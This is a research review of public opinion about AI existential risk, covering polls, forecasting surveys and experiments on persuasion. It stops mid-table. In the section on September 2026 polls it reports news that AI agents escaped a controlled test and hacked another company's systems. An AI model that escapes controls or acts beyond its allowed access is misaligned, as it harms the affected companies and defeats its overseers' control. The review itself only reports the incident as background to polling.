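In one experiment, American adults read about a fictional scientist with an elite education and a post at a leading university. Some then read a passage from his book that presented climate change as an established danger, while others read one arguing that it was too early to draw that conclusion. All of them then said whether they thought he was a trustworthy and knowledgeable expert.

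The scientist had the same credentials in both versions. When he warned of danger, people with individualistic values were over 70 percentage points less likely than people with egalitarian values to accept him as an expert. The gap reversed when he called the evidence unsettled, with egalitarians over 50 points less likely to accept him.

In the second passage, a man argued from uncertainty, and his audience disagreed about whether he was competent. If people treat arguments about AI the same way, a speaker who admits that nobody knows what will happen could reassure some listeners and lose all credibility with others.

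The experiment is also a problem for the trust account. If people trust experts because they already agree with them, trust does not explain their view of the danger. This may be true of some PABE participants. They associated GM crops with industrial farming, which many of them disliked, and that dislike could have come before their distrust of regulators and made the regulators' record look worse.

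On the other hand, if values had a strong effect, the PABE groups should have been obviously divided, but the researchers found remarkably few divisions. The findings are easier to reconcile if the studies measured different things. Marris and colleagues looked at which arguments people used, while Kahan and colleagues looked at which expert people believed on subjects that already divided Americans. People on both sides of a dispute can ask who is in control and still disagree about whom to trust.

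Critics also say the theory predicts too much division. It implies that telling the public about a scientific consensus will push people further apart, but most studies of such messages have not found this. AI may also divide people less neatly than climate change does. Some people who warn of an AI catastrophe run AI companies, so a listener who likes business and distrusts warnings about industry has no obvious side to take.

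### What the view predicts about AI

Very different people in the PABE groups reasoned about uncertainty in terms of trust and control. The groups are not evidence of how common this reasoning is, because the researchers chose participants for variety rather than to represent whole populations, and the Spanish and German groups each came from a single region.

Lundgren and Tallberg's seven-country survey, the large survey most relevant to AI, gives the trust account little support. If people judge an unpredictable technology by who controls it, those who distrust technology firms should be especially keen on AI regulation, but the survey found no significant link between trust in these firms and support for regulation.

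A defender of the view could reply that regulation gives power to governments, and many people who distrust companies distrust governments too. The PABE participants suspected companies of putting profit first, but they also doubted that regulators could control them. Someone with both suspicions might want AI under control but expect nothing from a new law. This is plausible, but a theory that can explain both a link and its absence predicts very little. To make it useful, its defenders have to specify in advance whose conduct people will judge.

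In Viscusi's pollution study, the scientists' credibility did not fully explain why respondents favoured the higher estimate, so some of the reaction to uncertainty seems to be independent of trust.

A better test would keep the ignorance the same and change only the controls. Researchers could tell two citizens' panels that a developer does not know what its next AI system will be able to do, and tell only one of them that independent inspectors can block its release. If both panels were equally worried, the ignorance itself would be the main cause. If the panel told about the inspectors were much calmer, control would matter more. The panels would need time to question the developer and any inspectors, as the Cambridge board did with its witnesses, because a promise of inspection may reassure people less once they ask who pays for it.

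Some of the controls that reassured people about medicines would be useless against an existential risk. A company can recall a harmful drug, and a regulator can punish those responsible, but neither is possible after human extinction. People who care about control would have to judge whether anyone can prevent the disaster. The Cambridge board tried to prevent its worst cases by forbidding the most dangerous experiments before anyone had carried them out.

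## What polls on AI catastrophe measure

Focus groups and laboratory tasks show how people reason, but they involve few people and seldom concern AI. Pollsters ask thousands of people about AI, and sometimes about human extinction, but they usually record only which listed answer each person picks. In 2026, the share of Americans who seemed to take an AI catastrophe seriously was 73%, 63%, 33%, 27% or 6%, depending on the question.

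### Four polls in September 2026

AI was in the news that month for alarming reasons. According to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, OpenAI had revealed over the summer that its AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) had escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company's systems. A researcher at Anthropic, a rival developer, then publicly quit over fears that AI could be on a path to wipe out humanity.

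Pollsters published at least four national surveys in the second half of September. Public First, a London research firm, ran one for Politico, and Blaze Media's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) gives the breakdown of responses. The others were a Reuters/Ipsos poll, the YouGov poll in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), and Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

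| Poll | Dates | Sample | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politico/Public First | 13–15 September | 2,064 adults | The risk that AI destroys humanity | 63% saw at least a moderate risk |
| CBS News/YouGov | 16–18 September | 2,051 adults | AI acting on its own to harm people | Most were worried |
| Reuters/Ipsos | Four days to 20 September | 1,277 adults | Whether AI companies do enough to prevent serious harm | 73% worried that they do not |
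| Quinnipiac University | Published 30 September | National poll of adults | Whether future AI could threaten human survival | 73% were very or somewhat concerned |

The two 73% figures match by coincidence, since one is about how companies behave and the other is about human survival. Only the first and last polls asked about the end of humanity. The phrase "harm people" in the CBS question could mean a single injury.

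Politico's 63% is the sum of the 17% of respondents who thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, the 20% who saw a significant risk and the 26% who saw a moderate one. A headline could accurately have used 17%, 37% or 63%, depending on which answers it counted. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) described these estimates of risk as fear, although a person can consider a risk moderate without being afraid of it. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that about two-thirds of respondents warned of a moderate risk, but only 26% chose that answer.

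It was easy to count as concerned in Quinnipiac's poll, because people only had to be somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially" threaten human survival. 35% were somewhat concerned, and another 38% were very concerned.

In October, Ipsos asked 2,545 adults for ABC News and The Washington Post how great a risk AI posed of various harms. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that 33% saw a high risk of human extinction. That is close to the 37% in Politico's poll who chose "significant" or worse, even though Ipsos used a panel recruited by random sampling and asked the question differently. Much of the gap between 63% and 33% probably comes from the pollsters' different cutoffs rather than from real disagreement between the two groups. Fewer people saw a high risk of extinction than of any other harm on the list, including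 AI hacking secure computers (73%), eliminating many jobs (65%), leaving people unable to make their own decisions (62%) and increasing inequality (54%).

A Russian poll in November asked whether fears that AI will escape human control are justified or exaggerated. According to Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ* (2026), 59% of 1,800 adults called them justified, 31% exaggerated, and 10% could not say. Russians over 60 were the most likely to find the fears justified (68%, against 49% of those under 30). But in the American poll for ABC News, young people were gloomier about AI's effect on society. The questions are too different to show whether the countries differ, because someone can think other people's fears are reasonable without sharing them.

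### One belief, several answers

Someone whose view of AI stays the same can count as worried in one poll and not in another, depending on the question. Suppose a woman puts the chance of extinction from AI this century at 5%. She can truthfully tell one pollster that she is very concerned, because 5% is a high chance of everyone dying, and tell another that the risk is moderate. If a third asks whether extinction is likely, she will say no, and if a fourth asks which two issues matter most to her, she may name prices and health care. She would count as worried in only the first two polls.

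The polls in the table below measure different things in the same way. The last two results come from The Argument magazine's May and June 2026 survey of 3,008 registered voters, which Jain (2026) describes in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*. The questions are paraphrased.

| Measure | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Concern | How concerned are you that future AI could threaten human survival? | 73% very or somewhat |
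| Perceived risk | How high is the risk of human extinction from the growth of AI? | 33% high |
| Probability, in words | Is humanity likely to go extinct because of AI? | 27% likely |
| Priority | Which two issues matter most to you? | 6% named AI |

Concern is the hardest of these to interpret. Since 2023, YouGov has asked Americans how concerned they are about the possibility that AI will end the human race. Respondents could report how much the possibility troubles them, given how likely they think it is. They could also report how bad the outcome would be, in which case almost everyone should be very concerned. When YouGov (2023) asked 1,989 adults that November, nearly half chose one of the two lowest levels of concern. Many people must therefore use the first reading, but the answers don't show how many use the second.

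The most striking gap is between how likely people think extinction is and how highly they rank AI as an issue. A quarter of The Argument's voters said that extinction was likely but did not name AI as one of their top two issues. They made up about 93% of those who expected extinction (25 of 27 percentage points). "Don't care", in Jain's title, overstates this result, because voters had only two choices and may have kept them for matters that politicians seem able to influence. Rethink Priorities found a similar preference for other priorities among people who rejected the extinction statement. Some respondents may also have called extinction likely because saying so had no consequences for them, without having thought about what would follow if it were true.

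Support for rules on AI is different from all four measures. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026), a report by a firm that tests political messages, describes respondents who backed six AI policies, including a compulsory "kill switch", whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Campaigners for a law may therefore not need to persuade people that AI could kill them, and pollsters can't infer that belief from support for the law.

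### Rankings of fear

Some pollsters avoid the problem of thresholds by asking people to compare dangers. In August 2025, YouGov asked 1,128 Americans to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Nuclear war came first with 55%, ahead of climate change (34%) and a pandemic (26%). In a follow-up to its first poll on AI and extinction in 2023, YouGov had found at least four other causes that concerned more people than AI did.

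Chapman University in California surveys Americans' fears every year. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) reports that AI reached the top ten for the first time in 2026, with fear that it would harm the political process third and fear that it would hurt the economy seventh. However, according to Gazzetta.gr's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους*, a Greek news report, this was also the first year the survey included questions specifically about worries over AI. AI's first appearance in the top ten therefore does not show that the fear had grown, because earlier surveys could not rank worries they had not asked about.

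The positions are also close together. Of the 1,221 adults surveyed, 51.9% were afraid of AI harming politics, which ranked third, and 49.7% were afraid of AI hurting the economy, which ranked seventh. This gap of 2.2 percentage points is smaller than the sampling error, which is at least about 3 points for a survey of this size.

Neither of these fears involves AI acting against people on its own. When Quinnipiac asked Americans to choose, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing so. CBS News describes the same order of worries. Quinnipiac also found that 74% of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. These answers fit the view that people judge a technology by whoever controls it, as the European focus groups on GM crops did, but they don't test that view, because someone could distrust the companies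 and fear the technology for unrelated reasons.

### Expecting surprises

Hardly any pollsters ask about unknown unknowns. The closest questions come from an October 2025 University of Wisconsin–Madison survey of 2,519 adults, reported in *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026). Respondents rated how far they agreed that using AI in science and technology would have harmful unintended consequences and, separately, that it would have valuable unintended outcomes.

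| | Harmful | Valuable |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed at least somewhat | 69.5% | 51.7% |
| Strongly agreed | 20.1% | 6.2% |
| Neither agreed nor disagreed | 19.3% | 31.0% |
| Disagreed at least somewhat | 11.1% | 17.3% |

Many Americans expect surprises in both directions, as supporters of the two-way argument do. At least 21.2% of respondents (69.5 + 51.7 − 100) must have agreed that both kinds of surprise were likely. But the public as a whole leans towards expecting harm, and people with firm opinions lean that way much more strongly. Some people tend to agree with whatever statement they read, which could have raised agreement with both statements but would not explain the difference between them.

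Among the same respondents, more agreed that AI would make life better for the average person (45.4%) than agreed that it would make life worse (34.9%). Many people apparently expect nasty surprises from AI but think it may be worth having anyway.

In these answers, people more readily imagine harmful surprises than helpful ones, which offers some support for the alarm account. The answers do not show that uncertainty causes worry, because the researchers did not vary how uncertain AI seemed. "Unintended" is also broader than "unimagined", since it covers well-known problems such as AI systems producing falsehoods.

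### The missing "don't know"

If nobody can foresee what AI will do, "I don't know" is a reasonable answer. How many people give it depends more on the kind of answer the question requires than on how hard the question is.

In Quinnipiac's poll, only 2% had no opinion on the question about human survival, while 13% had no opinion on whether AI would do more good or harm in their daily lives. Half of the people in the Reuters/Ipsos poll were unsure or gave no answer when asked whether AI was having a positive or negative effect on society, as were about a third when asked whether slowing its development would be good or bad. But only 4% did not choose between developing AI safely and staying ahead of other countries.

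Oddly, Americans seem less certain about AI's effect on their utility bills than about whether it will cause a catastrophe. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania, asked about AI's effects in February and March 2026. On household utility costs, 26% of respondents were unsure or didn't answer, and on competition with China, 30%.

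The most likely explanation is that people can say how concerned they are without making a forecast. Someone who has no idea whether AI will end humanity can still accurately answer "somewhat concerned", but they need some idea of how AI will affect their electricity bill to say whether the effect will be good or bad. Some of Quinnipiac's 35% may therefore mean that they do not know. The interview method also matters, because people choose "not sure" more often when they see it on a screen than when they have to volunteer it.

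Politico's poll has a related problem, because the 37% who did not see at least a moderate risk could include both people who thought AI was safe and people who had no idea. These are opposite reactions to an argument from ignorance. When the same poll asked about pausing AI development, 48% wanted a pause, 31% did not, and 22% did not know.

People's own ignorance about AI, as distinct from that of experts, has no clear relation to how much they worry in these surveys. In a late 2024 YouGov poll reported by MarketingProfs, 36% of Americans were concerned about AI ending the human race, compared with 49% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI. But in the Chapman survey, 46% of people who used AI at least weekly feared its effect on politics, compared with 55% of people who never used it. People can become familiar with AI by using a chatbot to write emails or by reading about AI's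 dangers, and the two may well push opinion in opposite directions.

### YouGov's question since 2023

Comparable long-run data on opinion about AI are rare, according to the research website Our World in Data. YouGov's question about the end of the human race is one of the few that pollsters have repeated over several years. The latest results for all adults are in YouGov (2025).

| Date | Very or somewhat concerned |
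|---|---|
| First poll, 2023 | 46% |
| November 2023 | 43% |
| November–December 2024 | 36% |
| March 2025 | 37% |
| June 2025 | 43% |

The first poll had 20,810 respondents, while the later ones had between about 1,100 and 2,000. With a margin of error of about 4 points on each of two polls, the margin on the difference between them is roughly

√(4² + 4²) ≈ 5.7 points

so the rise between March and June 2025 only just exceeds what chance could produce. The fall from 46% to 36% is more secure. Americans became less concerned about extinction during a period when AI systems were improving quickly, perhaps because the first burst of publicity had passed and daily life had gone on much as before.

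Concern has risen among liberals, a change the national figures don't show. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023. By September 2026, the figures were 61% and 44%.

Other surveys suggest the division is recent. In the Wisconsin survey of October 2025, Democrats and Republicans were almost equally likely to see AI as mostly or very risky for society (48.7% and 47.0%). By early 2026, YouGov found Democrats more concerned than Republicans that "a technology" would end the human race, by 46% to 37%. In the October 2026 poll for ABC News, 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction from AI. On a related question, Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that the share of Democrats with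 confidence in AI to act in the public interest fell from 56% to 44% between late 2024 and August 2026, while the Republican share rose from 45% to 56%.

The apparent gap between left and right depends on which answers a pollster combines. Blaze Media stressed the agreement in Politico's poll, where 17% on the left and 17% on the right thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. Adding the "significant" and "moderate" answers gives 72% on the left and 61% on the right, and most of that gap comes from the "significant" answers.

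One possible reason is the change of president. Donald Trump supports fast development and has called warnings about AI a hoax, so people may be siding with or against him. Who gives the warnings may matter too. In Engagious' first round of research, warnings from Elon Musk, OpenAI head Sam Altman and Anthropic head Dario Amodei were fairly convincing to liberals but not to conservatives. That would fit the experiment by Kahan and colleagues in which people's values influenced whom they accepted as an expert.

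Whatever the cause, the trend is awkward for any theory that people react to uncertainty in one characteristic way. Liberals and conservatives live with the same technology and the same lack of reliable forecasts. If uncertainty were enough to alarm people, or enough to reassure them, both groups should have moved in the same direction. (The liberals of 2026 are not all the same people as the liberals of 2023, however, and some who worry about AI may have changed their political label for other reasons.)

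### Incidents and warnings

The high September figures, Politico's 63% and Quinnipiac's 73%, are single readings. Without earlier answers to the same questions, they can't show a rise that could be credited to the hacking incident or the industry's own warnings. People had certainly heard about both. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% said they had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown, and Public First interviewed its sample while the warnings were still in the headlines.

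Where pollsters did repeat a question, opinion moved little:

- Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported in March that 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, according to Quinnipiac. In September it was 53%.
- Reuters and Ipsos recorded a rise in the share who thought AI was having a negative effect on society, from 36% in August to 39% in September. It was the highest figure since they began asking in March, but a change of 3 points is within the margin of error.
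- Annenberg's researchers interviewed 1,241 people in both early and mid-2026. The share expecting AI to have a negative effect on the country went from 42% to 39%, which was not a significant change. The second round ended on 19 July, before most of the news about the incidents.

Annenberg's survey could detect a shift in opinion, since it found that opposition to new data centres in people's own areas rose from 49% to 61% between the two rounds. Few Americans changed their minds about AI in general, which is harder to picture than a nearby building.

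The incidents may still have had an effect. A woman who uses a chatbot at work may still expect AI to be useful to her but become more afraid that it will one day escape control, and the repeated questions would not measure that change. To measure it, pollsters would have needed to ask the same people about extinction before and after the news. Even then, it would be hard to separate the effects of the incidents from those of the warnings, because they came so close together.

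### Percentages and odds

Asking for a number should remove the vagueness of answers like "concerned" and "moderate". In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, experts and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) estimated the chances of various disasters. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament and studies how to make predictions more accurate, also asked members of the public for numbers in a parallel survey of 912 college graduates.

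The graduates' median estimates, given in percentages, were 5% for human extinction by 2100 from any cause and 2% for extinction from AI. Their AI estimate fell between the superforecasters' 0.38% and the experts' 3%, so the public looked fairly sensible.

The institute then asked people from the same sample to answer instead by filling in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". Before they answered, it showed them ten reference points, such as the chance of a coin landing tails (1 in 2), of being killed by lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and of a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million).

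| Extinction by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as odds | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| From any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| From AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

In a world of 8 billion people, a 2% chance of extinction means an expected loss of 160 million lives, and a 1 in 30 million chance means an expected loss of about 270. A government would treat AI as one of its most urgent problems if it based its spending on the first figure, but would give it lower priority than ladder accidents if it used the second.

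The percentage format may push answers up. Most people think in whole percentages, so someone who wants to say "very unlikely, but not impossible" will tend to write 1% or 2%. The odds format may push answers down, because its examples included lightning and people may have rated extinction as even less likely than that. The institute changed the format and the examples together, so its results don't show how much each one affected the answers. A fuller experiment would have four groups, one for each combination of format (percentages or odds) and examples (common or rare). The rare examples in percentages would include lightning at about 0.0003%, and the common ones in odds would include rolling a five on a die, at 1 in 6.

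AI's share of the total risk was similar in both formats. The median for AI was 40% of the median for all causes when the graduates answered in percentages (2 out of 5), and 50% when they answered in odds (15 out of 30). Comparing medians this way is crude, but it suggests that the graduates had a fairly steady idea of how much AI contributes to the danger and almost no idea how large the danger is.

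The experts in the tournament also gave percentages, so comparisons between them and the public hold only for that format. AI Impacts, a research project that surveys AI researchers, has also found that the form of a question affects specialists' forecasts. In an interview, the institute's research director, Ezra Karger, said of its figures that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains" (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*).

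People can more easily give a probability for less extreme events. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports estimates, collected in May and June 2026, of the chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The public's estimate was 35%, compared with 62% for experts and 70% for superforecasters. Because 35% is about 1 in 3, the choice of format should matter far less here than it does for extinction.

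The result also suggests that laypeople may not exaggerate all the dangers of AI. When surveyed in 2022, the public gave extinction a higher probability than superforecasters did, but in 2026 it gave a serious accident a lower probability than they did. The surveys involved different people and deadlines, so the comparison may not be exact. But the difference is what one would expect if laypeople know about extinction from films and have heard little about how AI errors could disable a power grid, the kind of accident the forecasters most often had in mind.

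### What a stated 10% means

Suppose a respondent tells a pollster there is a 10% chance that AI will end humanity. If the answer reflects a belief about probability, it should stay at about 1 in 10 when the pollster asks for odds instead of a percentage. The graduates' answers make that doubtful. The belief should also affect what the person thinks is important, but most voters in The Argument's poll who called extinction likely gave AI no priority at all.

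The figure could simply reflect a mood, but Annenberg's results are evidence against a passing one. People's spring and summer answers about AI's effect on the country had a correlation of 0.64, where 1 would be a perfect match. That is nearly as high as the 0.66 for how often they said they used AI, which is a habit. A lasting attitude towards AI could still produce this stability, and opinions about extinction may be less settled than opinions about AI's effect on the country.

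Rather than 10%, someone who means "I have no idea" would more naturally say 50%, as Alexander recommended for statements about bloxors, or decline to answer.

The most plausible interpretation is that people who answer 10% usually start with a phrase, such as "unlikely, but not so unlikely that I would ignore it", and pick a number that seems to match it from the scale they are given. Their answers are still informative, because someone who says 10% very probably sees more danger than someone who says 1%. Pollsters can compare groups or follow a trend as long as they keep the question the same, but they cannot calculate expected deaths by multiplying the figure by the world's population.

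Experts' figures need similar care, but they come with more detail. The median estimate in the institute's 2026 expert panel was also 10%. This was the probability that, by 2100, AI would cause the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, assuming rapid AI progress up to 2030. Assuming slow progress, the median was 2%. A poll respondent who says 10% has usually not decided on the event, the deadline or the pace of progress.

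To find out what a respondent means, a pollster could ask for the chance both as a percentage and as odds, point out any conflict, and let the respondent decide which answer to change. If someone kept an answer of 10% and changed their odds to 1 in 10, the pollster would have better reason to think they believed the chance was 10%.

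## Whether arguments about AI risk change lay opinion

Since 2023, researchers and campaigners have tested whether arguments about AI risk change people's opinions, using short texts, news articles, headlines and live events. The arguments usually increased concern, but the size of the change depended heavily on how people gave their answers, who was in the audience and whether anyone argued back.

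### One argument each

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes a 2024 project in which each participant read one short argument that AI might threaten humanity. The project ran four polls of about 570 Americans in total, 500 of them in the main poll. Participants first estimated how likely it was that very advanced AI would cause humanity to go extinct or be "substantially disempowered". They then read one of eleven texts, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and made the estimate again.

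In the main poll of 500 people, about 100 (20%) raised their estimate, 75 (15%) lowered it and the other 65% didn't change it. The average rise was about 1.3 percentage points, which is small compared with the average estimate of 24%, and may be partly due to chance. If each of the 175 people who changed their estimate had been equally likely to raise or lower it, a gap at least that large between the two groups would still occur about one time in fifteen.

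The answer format itself had a large effect. Some people typed a number, some moved a slider, and others pressed a button for a range such as 5–25%. Those with buttons gave substantially lower estimates before they had read any argument. AI Impacts suggests that the buttons for very low ranges made low answers seem more acceptable, as the example of being killed by lightning may have done in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey. People with sliders changed their estimates more often in both directions, probably because it is hard to put a slider back in exactly the same place, so some of the apparent changes of mind were likely accidental.

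One of the eleven texts was a control, which had the same introduction as the others but argued only that AI might contribute substantially to music production. On average, participants found it the third most compelling of the eleven. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* suggested that the text makes a good case about music, and the question did not ask whether it made a good case about extinction. If so, the ratings are weak evidence about persuasion. The changes in probability make more sense, because only two of the ten real arguments did worse than the music text at raising estimates.

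However, only about 45 people read each argument, if the groups were equal in size. One participant in the project rated an argument 4 out of 5 and then cut their estimate from 26% to 0%. In a group of 45, that answer alone would lower the average by about 0.6 percentage points, nearly half the overall effect. AI Impacts calls the exercise a "small and scrappy poll", and its ranking of the arguments is best treated as a source of hypotheses.

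### Arguments that name no disaster

The full arguments are in AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*. None is the two-way argument, but two come fairly close to unknown unknowns:

- **Powerful black boxes:** Developers make AI systems by adjusting them repeatedly until they behave as desired, so nobody understands how they work inside, and powerful systems that nobody understands may have catastrophic side effects.
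- **Large impacts:** AI will have very large effects on society, and large effects generally raise the chance of large risks.

Both arguments were among the least effective at raising people's estimates of AI risk. The most effective were about people using AI to impose outcomes that others would find catastrophic, AI speeding up the development of other dangerous technologies, and events moving too fast for humans to control. This fits the idea that people respond less to abstract dangers than to ones they can picture, although "events moving too fast" is also fairly abstract.

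The two arguments may also have failed because they are not very good. The project's organisers had considered them among the weakest before seeing the results. "Large impacts" is especially easy to answer, since electricity production also has large effects and hardly anyone thinks it could end humanity. A reader who rejected that argument might still accept a better argument from ignorance. Unlike the two-way argument, both of the failed arguments also give a reason to expect harm.

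The argument from expert opinion did worst, though campaigners use it constantly. A commenter on the survey pointed out that the text gave 5% as an example of what experts believe. The median participant's estimate was 11%, so many people would have had to lower their estimates to agree with the experts. An argument meant to alarm people may therefore reassure those who already thought the risk was higher.

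### Larger effects without a control group

Other early tests found much larger changes. *Paper Summary* (Otto, 2023) describes a study by Alexia Georgiadis for the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns to raise public awareness of such risks. Georgiadis surveyed 500 Americans and Dutch people before and after they read one news article or watched one video. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. That 6.8-point rise is about five times the one in the AI Impacts poll.

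A full article or a video can explain more than a paragraph, so a larger effect is plausible. But the study had no control group. Everyone saw a warning about AI, and some participants may have raised their estimates because they guessed what the researchers hoped to find. The study also counted anyone whose estimate rose as more aware of the risk, and treated a fall as no effect. Scoring the main AI Impacts poll that way would have shown that arguments work on 20% of people and hidden the 15% who moved in the opposite direction.

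Other tests have had similar results. In one part of a follow-up, *AI x-risk in the news*, median concern rose by more than 2.5 points on a 0-to-10 scale after people saw an item from The Economist. In a pilot study by Wilson, 52% of participants became moderately or much more concerned about catastrophe after reading a three-minute explainer on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. Novelty may have increased the effect in the early studies. According to Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, about a third of Americans already know of the danger, so the same article might surprise fewer of them today.

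### When somebody argues back

In the first AI Impacts poll, participants often called an argument fairly compelling and then lowered their estimate of the risk, which puzzled the organisers. Each argument had a short list of counterarguments beneath it. Of the 40 people who saw counterarguments, 21 lowered their estimate, 7 raised it and 12 did not change it. When the organisers removed the counterarguments in later rounds, the average estimate rose.

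This result comes from fewer people than the 1.3-point rise, but it is harder to attribute to chance. If the 28 people who moved had been equally likely to move in either direction, a split as uneven as 21 to 7 would occur only about one time in 80. However, the people who saw counterarguments took part in different rounds from those who did not, so other differences between the rounds could have contributed.

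Some of the counterarguments are good, and someone who hears a strong objection for the first time has a reason to be less worried, so it would be wrong to conclude that people were tricked. The counterarguments also came last and went unanswered. A commenter suggested adding a reply to each one, which would show whether people were weighing the objections or were influenced by whatever they read last.

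On 22 June 2023, the Canadian organisation Munk Debates staged a live debate on whether AI research and development poses an existential threat. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued that it does, and the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell argued that it does not. The audience voted before and after, and Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) records a 3-point swing and a win for the sceptics.

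The vote is much less informative than the declared result suggests. Von Wendt (2023), in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, reports that the voting system failed at the end and the organisers had to collect the second vote by email. Support for the motion was 67% before the debate. The first figure for support afterwards was 61%, which the organisers later corrected to 64%. Nobody outside the organisation knows how many people replied, and those who took the trouble may have differed from those who did not. (Von Wendt, who sided with Bengio and Tegmark, counted a show of hands among the people visible behind the stage and found nearly a tie.)

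Munk Debates (2023) also announced that only 3% of the audience had changed their opinions, but a net swing shows just the minimum share who did. Suppose that 1,000 people voted both times, with 670 in favour before the debate and 640 afterwards. As few as 30 people (3%) could have changed their minds, all from support to opposition. But as many as 690 (69%) could have done so, if 360 supporters became opponents and 330 opponents became supporters. The higher figures are not absurd, since 92% had said beforehand that they were open to changing their minds.

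Both sides based part of their case on what nobody knows. According to Von Wendt's summary, Tegmark called for humility and said that people could not simply assume advanced AI would be safe or impossible, which is close to the two-way argument. Mitchell dismissed talk of an existential threat as ungrounded speculation, which treats a lack of evidence as a reason for calm. We cannot tell from the votes what effect either argument had, because the debate included many others.

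### An hour at Harvard

A live event at Harvard in March 2026 produced a clearer shift. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, of Harvard's physics department, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised objections he had collected beforehand. For example, he asked whether systems trained on human writing might be better at understanding human values. The audience also asked questions.

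Kestin and Soares (2026) report the results themselves in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, which compares the answers of the 89 people, out of about 180 attendees, who completed surveys both before and after the event. In the main question, respondents chose a range for the probability that future AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment if AI companies went ahead largely unimpeded. After the event, 29 people chose a higher range than before, 6 chose a lower one and 54 did not change their answer.

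The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, which the paper summarises as a rise from 50% to 70%. That overstates the typical change, because the answers were given in wide ranges and the median could only move by a whole range at a time. The mean, calculated from the midpoints of the ranges, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

People who knew less about the subject changed more:

| Earlier familiarity | People | Estimate rose | Estimate fell | Average change (points) |
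|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Self-described expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The last row represents only two people who lowered their estimates, so it is poor evidence that experts found the case unconvincing. The rest of the pattern is more solid, and the obvious explanation is that people who have already read the arguments have less to learn from a talk. But the survey asked about earlier familiarity only after the event. After an hour of surprising arguments, an attendee might have realised how little they knew and ticked "a little". Surprise could then explain both the change in the estimate and the low reported familiarity.

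People's average confidence in their own estimates also rose, from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale, and the share who felt very or completely confident rose from 17% to 28%. Those with little prior familiarity gained the most confidence (0.80 points). People who raised their estimates tended to become more confident, which Kestin and Soares take as a sign that these people had really updated their beliefs.

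An argument from ignorance should make people less confident, judging by experiments in which Walters and colleagues lowered people's confidence by asking them to list unknowns. Soares made a more definite claim, that sufficiently advanced AI poses a threat of extinction. His success shows that a positive case for danger can persuade newcomers, but it doesn't show how they would react to an expert who told them that nobody knows.

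The audience was also very unusual. Attendees had chosen to spend an evening on a book whose title predicts everyone's death, and 93% agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction before the talk. Their median estimate was then 50%, compared with the 5% that AI researchers gave in 2023, though the researchers were not told to assume that companies would be unimpeded. Some attendees may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, even in an anonymous survey. The event had no control group, and the speaker and the moderator both had an interest in its success.

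At Harvard, people became more worried after hearing counterarguments, unlike the participants in the AI Impacts poll. This may be because Soares could answer Kestin's objections, while the objections in the AI Impacts text went unanswered. But this is only a guess, because the audiences and the length of the discussions were also very different.

### Whether talk of extinction distracts from other harms

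Some critics accept that warnings about extinction can frighten people, but object that this fear reduces concern about present problems such as biased software. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this claim on 10,800 people in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. Theirs is the largest set of experiments on how warnings about AI affect opinion, and the most carefully designed of those covered here.

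They ran three experiments between February and June 2024. The first involved 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. They randomly assigned each participant to read five news headlines with opening lines about existential risks, five about immediate harms, five about benefits, or no headlines. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in writing would not affect the results.

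Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how significant their impact would be. The table shows how much higher or lower the ratings were among people who read the existential headlines than among those who read none.

| What people rated | First study | Second study | Third study |
|---|---|---|---|
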